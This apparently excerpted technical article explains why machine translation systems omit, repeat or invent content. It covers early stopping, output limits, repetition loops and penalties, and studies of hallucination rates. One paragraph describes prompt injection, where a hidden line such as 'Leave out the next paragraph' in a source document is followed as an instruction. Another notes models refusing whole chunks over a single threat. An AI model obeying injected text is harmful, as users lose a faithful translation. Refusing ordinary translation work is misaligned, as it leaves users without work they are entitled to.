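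Their remedy further lowers a translation's score when the end-of-sequence token is not clearly more probable than the next-best token. The penalty grows with the translation's length, up to a cap. In the invented language, this cut omissions from 2.7% of texts to 1.5%. They also tried it on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to translate Chinese into English. Among 100 documents of about six sentences each, the number with omissions fell from 14 to 10, while the number with additions rose from 4 to 5. In one case, the translation of a customer's message had stopped after a question about how long a restaurant needed to prepare the food, and the remedy restored the next sentence, "Can you help me ask?"

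The remedy corrected four of the seven omissions at the end of a document and none of those elsewhere. When a passage is missing from the middle, beam search has usually discarded the complete version long before the final ranking. Shao and colleagues also note that the end-of-sequence token tends to be probable after any full stop, which makes an omission at a sentence boundary hard to recognise. The landlord's letter in the first section would be an example.

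Most chat systems don't use beam search, so this account doesn't apply to them directly. With sampling, the software can stop at any point where the end-of-sequence token has some probability, and a long document has many such points. If the probability of stopping were 0.1% at each paragraph break, a text of 1,000 paragraphs would have a 63% chance of ending early. At temperature zero, the software stops only if the end-of-sequence token is the most probable one. In both cases, the risk of stopping early depends largely on how well the model has been trained to keep that token's probability low until the end of the text.

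### Losing the place in the source

When a translation skips three pages and then continues to the end, the most likely cause is attention, since early stopping can't explain why the translation resumes. Suppose clauses 4 and 9 of a contract both end with "The tenant must inform the landlord in writing." After translating this sentence in clause 4, the model has to find what comes next. If its attention settles on the copy in clause 9, it will continue with clause 10. The translation will read well, but everything in clauses 5 to 9 except the shared sentence will be missing.

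This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Attention does become less focused in longer texts. Zhang and colleagues measured its entropy, which is higher when attention is spread over more tokens. The average was 2.65 when their model translated single sentences and 4.0 when it translated documents of 512 tokens. Attention spread evenly over about 14 and 55 tokens would have these same entropies.

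Wider attention isn't necessarily harmful, since a model needs context to choose the right pronoun. Zhang and colleagues tried to sharpen attention by scaling its scores according to text length. On its own, this raised BLEU on the parliamentary debates from 31.2 to 31.4. When they combined it with varied training lengths, the gap in entropy between sentences and documents narrowed, but BLEU fell from 32.1 to 31.9. If unfocused attention were a major cause of errors in these models, sharpening it would probably have raised BLEU more.

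Tying each source sentence to its translation seems to help more. *Non-Autoregressive Document-Level Machine Translation* (2023) studied models that produce all the words of a translation at once. In an example text, quality was good at the start and poor at the end, but it stayed steady when the researchers gave each source sentence and its translation a shared tag to mark them as a pair. These models don't predict token by token whether to stop, so ordinary early stopping can't explain the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, a conventional model with a similar restriction scored 22.5 on TED talks, against 18.5 for a standard model trained on the same documents.

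Both results suggest that keeping track of the current place in the source is hard and that explicit links between sentences make it easier. But neither experiment traced attention through an actual omission or showed that it had jumped to a similar sentence. A simple, direct test would be to insert the same sentence at two points in a document and check whether the text between them goes missing more often than without the repetition.

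### Running into the output limit

A model can translate every sentence correctly and still return an incomplete document because the software cuts off its output. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 accepts 131,072 tokens of input but can generate only up to 8,192. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, one reply holds about 6,300 words, or 25 pages of a 200-page contract, although the whole contract would fit into the input. Most of the other open models tested had the same output limit, while EuroLLM, a model for European languages, was limited to about 4,000 tokens.

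A source text that fits within the output limit can have a translation that exceeds it. In the TED talks that Peng and colleagues used, the French versions had between 17% and 26% more tokens than the English ones, depending on the test set. At that rate, a document of 7,500 English tokens would need about 9,000 in French. The difference depends on the language pair and on how the model splits words into tokens, and it can be much larger for languages whose words are split into many small pieces.

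Some programs also silently cut off the end of a source text that is too long for the model. The model then translates everything it receives and stops normally, so the interface shows no error. Wang, Lin and colleagues note that long context windows have made this much less common, but it can still happen with older translation models, which often accept only 512 or 1,024 tokens.

A reply that reaches the output limit will be incomplete however good the model is, though newer models usually have higher limits. Users can check whether a translation will fit by comparing the limit with the translation's expected length, plus any reasoning that counts towards the limit.

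### Turning into a summary

A model that summarises a document instead of translating it loses text throughout but may still reach the last page, so checking that the ending is there won't reveal the loss. Wang and colleagues tested open models on a Chinese novel cut into chunks of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Given chunks of 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM stopped translating and summarised the text in English. About 4,000 tokens was also the most it could generate in one reply, but the output limit alone doesn't explain the summary, since a model that reached it would break off.

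The training data of general language models is a likely explanation. In that data, a long document followed by a much shorter text is probably more often a summary than a translation, and long replies of any kind are rare. A model may therefore become more likely to summarise as the input grows, even when it is instructed to translate. This explanation fits EuroLLM's behaviour, but the study did not test it, and results from one model on one novel don't show how common the problem is.

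Some researchers now use prompts to discourage models from summarizing instead of translating. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included a method that translates in several steps. At three of those steps, they told the model that this was a full translation, "not a summary". They did not compare results with and without the warning, so we don't know whether it works.

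### What changes with larger models

Tan and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on newer models, and their results differ from those for the TED talks. They had nine models, including GPT-5.2, translate fiction in single segments and in chunks of about 2,048 words, longer than any chunk in the TED experiment. A language model scored the translations by marking errors sentence by sentence, and all nine models did better with the long chunks. GPT-5.2's score rose from 83.4 to 90.0 out of 100. At this length, the extra context evidently helped these models more than the length hurt them.

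But they had chosen chunks of 2,048 words partly to avoid omissions. They report that language models tend to leave out a significant amount when the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens, although they don't say how much or which models. Every translated chunk was between 80% and 120% as long as its source. That rules out the loss of half a chunk, but a translation could omit one sentence in ten and still fall within that range. They also caution that language models used as judges sometimes overlook missing content. Models since TowerBase can probably take longer inputs before they start to omit text, but there is no sign that the omissions have gone away.

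The reasons are harder to establish for commercial models. The experiments that tie omissions to training length required retraining the model, and the work on early stopping required its internal probabilities. Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model and usually get limited access to its probabilities, if any, but they can change how they present the text.

In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) compared two ways of translating documents with GPT-4o-mini and two small open models. When they asked for a whole document in one reply, the output for the ten longest documents was clearly shorter than the reference. The gap shrank when they sent one segment at a time in a continuing conversation, with all earlier segments and translations kept in the context. By the end of such a conversation, the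 context holds about as much text as when the model translates the document in one go, so a long context alone can't account for the missing text. With one segment per request, the model also can't end the document early, because the next request arrives anyway, and it doesn't have to find its place, because the request contains the segment to translate. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

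## Why systems repeat passages and invent content

In the TED talk experiment, repeated text partly hid the sentences TowerBase had left out. Repetition and invention both add text that the source doesn't justify, but they have different causes. A repetition loop continues because each repeat makes the next one more probable. Invented content can come from bad training data, unfamiliar input or, in general language models, a tendency to do something other than translate.

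### How a loop sustains itself

Once a model has written a sentence, it becomes more likely to write it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect in a language model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. After one earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens had become more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Strings of random words followed the same pattern, but the probability rose faster and reached a higher level for ordinary sentences.

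The same rise keeps the model from picking the end-of-sequence token. After each full stop, the model can end the text, go on to the next source sentence or start the same sentence again. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so if the first word of the repeated sentence reaches 0.98, all other tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, share the remaining 0.02.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, calculate how long a loop will last. If *q*₁ to *q*ₗ are the probabilities of the *L* tokens in the repeated passage, the chance of one more complete copy is their product:

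$$Q = \prod_{l=1}^{L} q_l$$

The chance of several more copies is the product of the *Q* values for each copy. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. The chance of one more copy is then 82%, but the chance of 50 more is only 0.004%. If the probability per token rises to 0.999, these chances rise to 98% and 37%. A small increase in the probability per token can therefore turn a few repeats into a loop that runs to the output limit.

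A whole passage can recur in the same way. In the contract from the previous section, clauses 4 and 9 both end with "The tenant must inform the landlord in writing." When the model has written this sentence for the second time, its output already contains the sentence followed by clause 5. If the model copies that sequence, it will produce clauses 5 to 9 again.

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for the parts of a model that drive this copying. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small language models and compared each neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before and after a repetition began. A few neurons became much more active, and their activity grew as the repetition went on. Switching these neurons off in new texts removed up to 25% of the repetitions, or 35% with the best settings, so the neurons contribute to loops, but most loops occurred without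 them. Forcing them on produced new loops. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began to copy sentences it had written earlier.

It is less clear why models learn to copy so readily. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts two explanations. One is that loops come from repetitive training text. Experiments support this, since models repeat less if their training blocks attention to repeated words. The other is that loops come from copying circuits that form inside the network. Both can be true, because the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether such circuits form. Some copying is useful, since a translation has to spell a name the same way on page 90 as on page 2.

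Short translations rarely end in a loop, where the model repeats a string until generation stops, but those that do are much worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, had Llama 2 7B translate news and other texts between English and either German or Chinese, with one example translation in the prompt. Between 0.2% and 1.5% of the outputs looped. For Chinese into English, BLEU was 2.1 on these outputs and 19.1 on the normal ones. Switching off neurons associated with repetition reduced the loops in that direction by only 9%.

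A long translation has more points at which a loop can start, and a single loop can use up the space needed for the rest of the text. In 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues still named repetition as a weakness of whole-document translation. Repetition also depends on the model's size and type. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes it as a fallback for models uncertain about the next token, more common in small models, while larger ones more often hallucinate. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned in models that write out their reasoning. If such a model loops while reasoning, it may reach the output limit before it has translated anything.

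### Why greedy decoding and beam search loop more

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it can't leave a loop as long as the repeated token ranks first, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Hiraoka and Inui note that people often use greedy decoding when they need reproducible output, which anyone translating contracts would naturally want.

Beam search keeps several candidates, but they may all be in the same loop. The ranking rule from the previous section also favors loops. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a translation have an average log-probability of −0.5, and the model then repeats a sentence for 400 tokens at −0.01 each. The average over all 500 tokens is about −0.11. An accurate translation that continues at −0.5 per token still averages −0.5, so beam search ranks the loop higher.

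Sampling can end the repetition because it occasionally draws less probable tokens. But most software first discards improbable tokens. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. At that threshold, a repeated token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one left, so the software must pick it. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They tested eleven models with up to 9 billion parameters by repeating sentences and other short texts up to 200 times. Depending on the model, half of the sentences were locked at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the texts were still locked at the end of the test, compared with none when no tokens were discarded.

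However, a loop can last without being locked. Chen and Wang also had two models write 360 structured texts each, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 new tokens per text. The table below shows how many texts looped until they reached this limit.

| Sampling method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no tokens discarded | 53 | 40 |
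| Temperature 1, no tokens discarded | 24 | 0 |

Most of the improvement came from the higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. In a translation, those tokens are often wrong words. Even in these writing tasks, Llama produced less of what was requested at the settings that eliminated its loops. It produced 47% of the requested items, compared with 66% at the recommended settings.

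### What a repetition penalty costs

Many programs let users set a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already occurred. This can damage a correct translation, because the penalty applies equally to the start of a loop and to a sentence that the source repeats. If the software also counts the tokens in the prompt, it can penalise a name that the translation should copy from the source.

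Chen and Wang analyse a popular penalty called DRY, which people use mainly with models on their own computers. It lets words recur but penalises the continuation of a sequence that matches earlier text. If the last *M* tokens match and *M* is at least 2, the default penalty on the token that would extend the match is

$$d = 0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

The software subtracts *d* from the token's logit, the raw score from which it computes the probability. This divides the token's odds by *e* to the power of *d* if the competing tokens carry no penalty.

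We can test this on the sentence repeated in clauses 4 and 9, counting each word as one token and assuming that clause 4 is recent enough for the software to compare. When the model has written "The tenant must inform the" in clause 9, five tokens match and the penalty is 4.3. This would lower the probability of "landlord" from 99% to about 58%. If the model still picks "landlord", six tokens match and the penalty rises to 7.5, which would lower the probability of "in" from 99% to about 5%. The model will probably write something other than "in writing", and the contract may no longer require written notice.

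In Chen and Wang's experiments, models followed requests to repeat text verbatim in more than 90% of cases without the DRY penalty and in about 10% with it. DRY also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. Simpler penalties can distort ordinary phrases. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

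A weak penalty does less damage but may not stop the loop. One common type deducts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already occurred. At a setting of 1.0, it left at least 77% of the test texts locked in a loop in ten of the eleven models. DRY can also miss loops because, to protect formatting, it stops counting a match at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Its penalty therefore stays small when the repeated text has many of these marks. In the free-writing tests, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between such marks. Stretches this short are common in tables, forms and dialogue.

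Chen and Wang used a penalty that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. When it replaced DRY's usual rule, only one of 1,800 structured texts looped to the limit. The new penalty interfered less with legitimate repetition than DRY did, but still caused many failures. In a copying test with 160 attempts per model, two models succeeded 126 and 120 times without a penalty, 76 and 62 times with the new one, and 29 and 17 times with DRY. So for contracts, forms and other texts with fixed wording, it is safer to leave penalties off and check the finished translation for loops.

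### Duplicates where chunks meet

Some repeated passages result from how software splits a document and supplies context, rather than from the model's probabilities. The software may let chunks overlap so that the model has some context at each boundary. If it then fails to remove one of the two translations of the overlapping text, the passage appears twice. The same happens when a model translates sentences it was given only as context.

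A passage duplicated this way usually appears exactly twice, once on each side of a chunk boundary, and the text then continues normally. The wording may differ because the model translated the passage in two separate requests. If the paragraph on the deposit falls in an overlap, one version might begin "We are withholding the deposit" and the other "We will keep your deposit". A program that searches for identical sentences would miss this pair. A loop, by contrast, tends to repeat the same words many times and can occur anywhere in a chunk.

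A higher temperature or a repetition penalty won't remove a passage duplicated where two translated segments were joined. Each request returned a correct translation, and the error is in the code that joined them.

### Memorised sentences and mismatched training pairs

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) reports the classic experiments on invented content. The experiments used small encoder-decoder models and about 160,000 German-English sentence pairs from TED talks. The results no longer reflect the quality of current systems, but they remain some of the clearest evidence that training data can cause hallucinations.

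In their first experiment, on memorisation, they trained ten models on different random subsets of the data. For each sentence, they compared translations from models that had trained on it with translations from models that hadn't. A large difference meant that a model could translate the sentence only if it had memorised it. One such sentence was *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam*, paired with the English "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

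The researchers then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others and put a common word in front of each, trying 30 different words. They counted a hallucination if a previously reasonable translation changed so much that almost no words were the same. This happened to 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the others. When they measured memorisation more strictly, by requiring the translation to match the reference exactly, the figures were 8 and 4.

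For the second experiment, the researchers added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. In each pair, the English had nothing to do with the German. They tried four patterns of mismatch and tested each model on the same 21 German sentences:

| Mismatched pairs added | Result on 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Many sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations, none of them repetitive |
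| Many sources, all with the same few targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target |
| The same few sources, each with many different targets | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
| The same few sources, always with the same wrong targets | The wrong targets, word for word |

The test sentence *das ist eine unerfreuliche situation, die wir künftig vermeiden wollen* means "this is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future". The model trained with a few recurring targets translated it as a statement by a football player about a victory. The model trained with many targets per source produced a rambling sentence about the United States that repeated "has been in the past".

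The last two patterns used the test sentences as sources, so those models had learned wrong translations for these inputs. The other two models had not trained on the test sentences and still hallucinated. The percentages are rough because they are based on 21 sentences, and the rates were lower from English to German. Ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the problem, since all four models had BLEU scores between 33.3 and 34.0 on the standard test set, compared with 33.7 for the model trained without mismatched pairs.

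Something similar seems to have happened unintentionally. In the hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues collected, Vasileva and Sim found the sentence "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times as the translation of unrelated sources. Raunak and colleagues' second pattern would produce this result if the training data contained many hotel reviews paired with the wrong text.

These errors can also spread from one model to the next, because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the German training sentences, as a developer would to create training data for a smaller model. An automatic check flagged 41 suspicious pairs in the original data, 120 in the output of the model trained on clean data, and 688 in the output of the model trained with a few recurring target sentences.

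### How much each new word depends on the source

Another explanation is that the model relies too heavily on the text it has already written and too little on the source. It may then continue that text plausibly without translating anything. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each contributes in an English-to-French encoder-decoder. Their method traces each prediction back through the network and divides the credit between the source tokens and the previous output tokens, so that the two shares add up to one.

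The first token depends entirely on the source. As the translation grows, each token depends less on the source and more on the output so far, with a large drop in the source's influence at the end-of-sequence token. The decision to stop therefore depends more on the output than the choice of any other token does. This matters for both omissions and loops because the output alone doesn't show whether the translation covers the whole source.

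Some of the decline in the source's influence is normal. Once the model has written "31", it needs the source to choose "March" but mostly needs its own output to get the grammar right. The decline becomes a problem when that output is wrong. When Voita and colleagues started the model's translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share of influence dropped sharply at every later position, even if the false start was only one token long. During training, the model had always continued correct human translations, so it hadn't learned to recover from its own errors. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. A training method that avoids it made the model rely more on the source.

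Language models show the same decline. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) found that the source's influence fell throughout the output in translations from Chinese into English. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that the translation generated so far also gained influence as it grew. In one case, the source's contribution fell steeply while the model copied an example translation from its prompt.

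The design of decoder-only models may add to the problem. An encoder-decoder model has a separate attention step for the source, while a decoder-only model attends to the source and its own output in the same step, so more attention to one leaves less for the other. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) shows mathematically that the source's influence on this step can shrink as the output gets longer.

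Long documents should make it harder for a model to attend to the source sentence it is translating. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 20-token sentence would receive half of it at the end of a translation of the same length. The same sentence at the end of a 2,000-token document would receive 0.5%, because attention would also be spread over the rest of the document and its translation. Real models concentrate their attention much better, but they still have to pick out the right sentence from far more text. An invented sentence also stays in the output and can influence everything that follows.

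However, real hallucinations don't fit the simplest version of this theory. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked them by adding typing errors, capital letters or stray words to English sentences before translation into Chinese. In one case, a few misspellings turned a sentence about Republicans living abroad into a rule about deleting comments on a website. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations. But in the hallucinations, the model relied on a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, and kept relying on them instead of moving through the sentence.

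*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) supports this account. In normal German-to-English translations, attention moved around the source during roughly the first quarter of the output and then became more concentrated. In hallucinations, it was concentrated from the first step, so the problem was present before the output was long enough to outweigh the source.

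A falling source contribution is therefore not enough to explain invented content, since it also occurs in good translations. It may still make errors more likely or harder to recover from in long texts. But Voita and colleagues used sentences of 16 to 29 tokens, and Xu, Agrawal and colleagues analysed at most 15 tokens of output, so applying either result to a document of several thousand tokens is an extrapolation.

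### When a language model does something other than translate

Wang, Li and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B with a prompt containing only the word "English", the source text, and the name of the target language. The model failed to write in the target language in 45% of translations into German and 33% of translations into Chinese. The problem became rare when the prompt included one example translation. Llama 2 is an old model with little training in following instructions, but the experiment illustrates how much it helps to make the task clear.

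A newer model may understand the task and still refuse it. Vasileva and Sim found refusals triggered by obscenities, threats and copyrighted material. This could be a serious problem for long documents, because a single threat in a witness statement might cause the model to refuse an entire chunk, including pages it would have translated if it had received them separately.

Other models translate the text but embellish it. An English description of a balcony mentioned "a view of the sea", which the Italian translation called "breathtaking". Another translation added "please" to a request for a way to sort comments. Such words are common in texts of this kind, which probably makes models more likely to add them. They are also hard to notice because they fit the context.

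The same ability can improve a translation. Vasileva and Sim also found a model that expanded "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room" and translated "Al's was around the corner" with the Italian for "Al's shop". Translators approved of both changes, since Italian readers may not understand the original expressions. But if Al's had been a bar, "shop" would have been an invention. A checker may need the rest of the document or knowledge of the world to tell a helpful explanation from a false one.

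A source can also contain text that looks like a request. If an exam paper includes the question "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may write "Lima" instead of translating it. If a business letter ends with "Please send us a short summary", the model may produce the summary. If a story stops mid-scene, the model may continue it. An encoder-decoder trained only on translations is unlikely to answer questions or follow commands in the source, because its training data pairs them with their translations.

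A decoder-only model receives the instruction and the source text as one sequence. Quotation marks or tags can show where the source begins and ends, but they are also tokens, and the model may disregard them. Someone could exploit this by hiding a sentence such as "Leave out the next paragraph" in a document, which security researchers call prompt injection. The design makes it possible for a model to follow source text as an instruction, but we can't infer from the design how often this happens in ordinary documents.

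### Do dedicated translation models rarely invent content?

Dedicated translation models generally invent little when the text is similar to their training data. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had an encoder-decoder model, trained on data that included news, translate 10,000 English news sentences into Chinese. They flagged possible hallucinations with two combinations of automatic detectors and checked them by hand, confirming 8 from one combination and 10 from the other. The detectors will have missed some, so the true rate was at least 0.1%, which is consistent with the 0.2% to 2% in earlier work that Guerreiro and colleagues cite.

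A model can hallucinate often when it translates kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained an encoder-decoder on a standard collection of English and German texts and tested it on other kinds of material. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words or word pairs with the human reference translation. By this measure, the model hallucinated in 6% of sentences from legal texts, 8% from TED talks, 18% from medical texts, 34% from film subtitles and 43% from texts about information technology.

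These figures are almost certainly too high. If the reference for a menu command is "Cancel" and the model produces "Abort", the method flags a usable translation because the two have no words in common. This is most likely to happen with short texts, such as subtitles and software menus. But even if only a tenth of the flagged IT translations were real hallucinations, the rate would be over 4%.

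Unusual formatting alone can make a system invent content. In tests by Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, a German legal sentence in capital letters, about the right to choose one's profession, became "THE PRIVACY OF ANY OTHER CLAIM, EXTRAINING STANDARDS", followed by similar text. Contracts often put headings and warnings in capitals. A dedicated translation model is much less likely to refuse, comment or answer a question instead of translating, but its accuracy on news articles is weak evidence of how it will handle an unusual document.

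## How often language models fail, and at what length

Researchers have counted different errors at different lengths, so there is no single failure rate for language models. On short texts, four commercial models from 2024 and 2025 produced a confirmed hallucination in about one of every 3,000 translations. When translating a novel, most of seven open models from 2024 became much worse when the chunks reached 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Human raters have scored newer models on whole chapters, but their scores combine omissions with every other kind of error.

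### A novel in longer and longer chunks

In *Large Language Models Effectively Leverage Document-Level Context for Literary Translation* (2023), Karpinska and Iyyer hired translators to judge GPT-3.5's translations of literary paragraphs in 18 language pairs. The model did better when it translated a whole paragraph at once than when it worked sentence by sentence, but the translators still found occasional omissions.

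Two years later, Wang and colleagues tested a whole book. This is the study in which EuroLLM wrote a summary instead of a translation. The researchers picked one Chinese novel at random from a public collection, cut it into chunks of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and had seven open models translate it into English:

- EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters
- Aya Expanse, with 8 and 32 billion
- Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion
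- Qwen2.5, with 14 and 72 billion

All seven received the same standard prompt. The researchers then used their tool, SEGALE, to match source sentences with their translations, score the quality of the matched sentences, and count those left unmatched.

Most of the models became sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and unmatched sentences accounted for a significant part of the decline. Qwen2.5-72B was the one clear exception. Its quality changed much less with length and improved slightly up to 4,000 tokens, presumably because the extra context helped. Size may partly explain the difference, since the 14-billion-parameter version of the model also declined sharply. But so did Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost as large as Qwen2.5-72B, so a user can't assume that a big model will translate long chunks well.

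A reasonable guess is that 4,000 tokens correspond to 2,000 to 4,000 English words, or 8 to 16 pages. The researchers counted tokens in the Chinese source, and the conversion depends on the tokenizer. By this estimate, translating a chunk of 8,000 tokens would take about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of English. That can exceed the output limit of most of these models, so some of the loss at the longest setting may be text that the software cut off. The output limit is a less likely explanation for a decline at 4,000 tokens, except in EuroLLM, whose limit is lower.

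The count of unmatched sentences includes both omissions and additions, so a model that skipped two pages could get the same figure as one that invented two pages. Each unmatched sentence also received the worst possible quality score, so the fall in quality partly reflects the rise in unmatched sentences. The tool also undercounted gaps when the researchers tested it by deleting sentences from translations.

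The study's biggest limitation is that it tested only one novel in one language direction. It is good evidence that open models of that generation often couldn't translate as much text as they could accept, though it is weak evidence for a precise limit. For example, most of these models managed 2,000 tokens of Chinese fiction, but that length may not be safe for a German contract.

### Hallucinations in short texts

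We have much more data on short texts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, sampled 370,000 English texts for each of 11 target languages from WMT materials and a large web collection. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated all of them, producing about 16 million translations. Professional linguists then checked the translations flagged by at least two of three language models acting as judges, and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

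That is about 0.03%, or one translation in 3,000. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because the judges will have missed some cases and the linguists may have rejected doubtful ones.

The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for source texts of fewer than 50 characters. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, or roughly one to five sentences, and rose steadily for longer texts. The researchers suggest that very short texts give a model too little context and that attention drifts in longer ones, but they didn't test either explanation. The high rate for short texts also matters for long documents, because headings, table cells and form labels often have fewer than 50 characters, and software that splits a contract into segments may send each of them to the model alone.

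Failures that are rare in any one sentence can also become likely over a long text. A contract of 50,000 words has about 2,500 sentences. If each had a one in 3,000 chance of a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in the contract would be about 57%. Legal sentences may be easier or harder to translate than the texts in the study, so this figure is only an illustration.

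The researchers counted four kinds of hallucination: untranslated text, output in the wrong language, invented additions and repetition. They did not count omissions, so a translation could lack half of its source and still be classed as faithful. The figure of one in 3,000 therefore does not measure how often text is missing.

One of the additions is a small detail. The source was "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." In the Chinese translation, the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. In another case, a model correctly translated a sentence about a hotel in Beijing and then repeated one Chinese character over and over.

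#### Why the published rates are so much higher

The same study used its 5,435 confirmed cases as a test set, HalloMTBench, and had 17 language models translate the source texts again. Most of the models hallucinated on between 33% and 58% of the texts. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, did much worse, at 84.0%.

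Every text in the set had already caused at least one model to hallucinate, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Quoting GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate of a third without explaining how the researchers chose the texts would mislead readers. The results are useful for comparing models on difficult texts. They also show that older tests had become too easy, since leading models had hallucination rates close to 0% on them.

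Even the comparison between models needs care. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which came second and third, were also two of the three judges, and models may be lenient towards output like their own. The researchers compared the judges with human experts and found 94% to 100% agreement, depending on the kind of error. But they used the confirmed cases, which the same judges had flagged, so this check can't show how many hallucinations the judges missed or how often they would flag a good translation.

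The models also differed in how they failed. Of the confirmed hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini, 69% were in the wrong language, and the share for Gemini 2.0 Flash was similar. The models tended to confuse related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, or to write Chinese instead of Japanese. Of the confirmed hallucinations from Qwen3-Max, 69% were invented additions. Readers usually notice a sentence in the wrong language, and software can easily detect it. An invented detail in a fluent sentence is much harder to find, so a model with fewer hallucinations overall may not be the safer choice.

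The number of cases also varied by target language. There were 1,025 for Portuguese, 784 for Japanese and 698 for Vietnamese, but only 51 for Chinese. All 11 sets of translations were the same size, so testing only translations into Chinese would have made the four models look about 20 times as reliable as testing only translations into Portuguese.

### Whole documents at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 competition covered newer models and longer texts. Of the systems that Kocmi and colleagues evaluated for the organisers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and came first in 14 language pairs. For most pairs, human raters marked the errors in each segment and then scored it from 0 to 100. The table shows the scores of the best system for four target languages, with the average length of the English documents in each domain.

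| Domain | Words per document | Czech | Japanese | Chinese | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 145 | 87.7 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 71.0 |
| News | 640 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Social media | 990 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| Fiction | 4,960 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 96.8 |

The longest documents got the highest scores in 11 of the 12 target languages for which raters scored translations from English on a scale of 0 to 100. The best systems scored 96 to 98 on the two fiction chapters, which would be hard to explain if those systems had regularly dropped pages.

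But the table doesn't show that length is harmless, because the domains differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. The organisers deliberately chose difficult news, speech and social media texts, but had too few stories to do the same for fiction. The speech texts were automatic transcripts with recognition errors. Kocmi and colleagues also suspect that raters who are looking for errors give high marks to fiction that is correct but flat.

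The competition's rules also kept many omissions out of the human evaluation. Entrants had to pass an automatic check that every document was there with its paragraph boundaries intact. The organisers' own language models faced a similar check, with the fallback to single paragraphs described in the first section. A translation that skipped three paragraphs would normally have failed the check and never reached the raters, though they could still find a sentence missing from inside a paragraph. The scores therefore describe language models combined with a simple automatic check. That is encouraging for anyone who builds such a check, but the scores are little guide to the raw output of a single request.

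#### What the share of whole documents can tell us

GPT-4.1 translated 97.1% of the data without falling back to paragraph-by-paragraph translation, the highest share of the models tested. This share is the closest measure of how often each model failed on whole documents. A failure didn't necessarily mean missing text, since merged paragraphs also counted as failures.

The other models' shares suggest that size helps, but only up to a point. Aya Expanse reached 43.2% with 8 billion parameters and 54.9% with 32 billion. Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.7%, and the much larger and newer Qwen3-235B reached 65.6%. But DeepSeek-V3, the largest model whose size the organisers list, had 57.2%, well below the 70.6% of Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. Similarly, in the book experiment, one large model stayed steady while another of similar size did not stand out.

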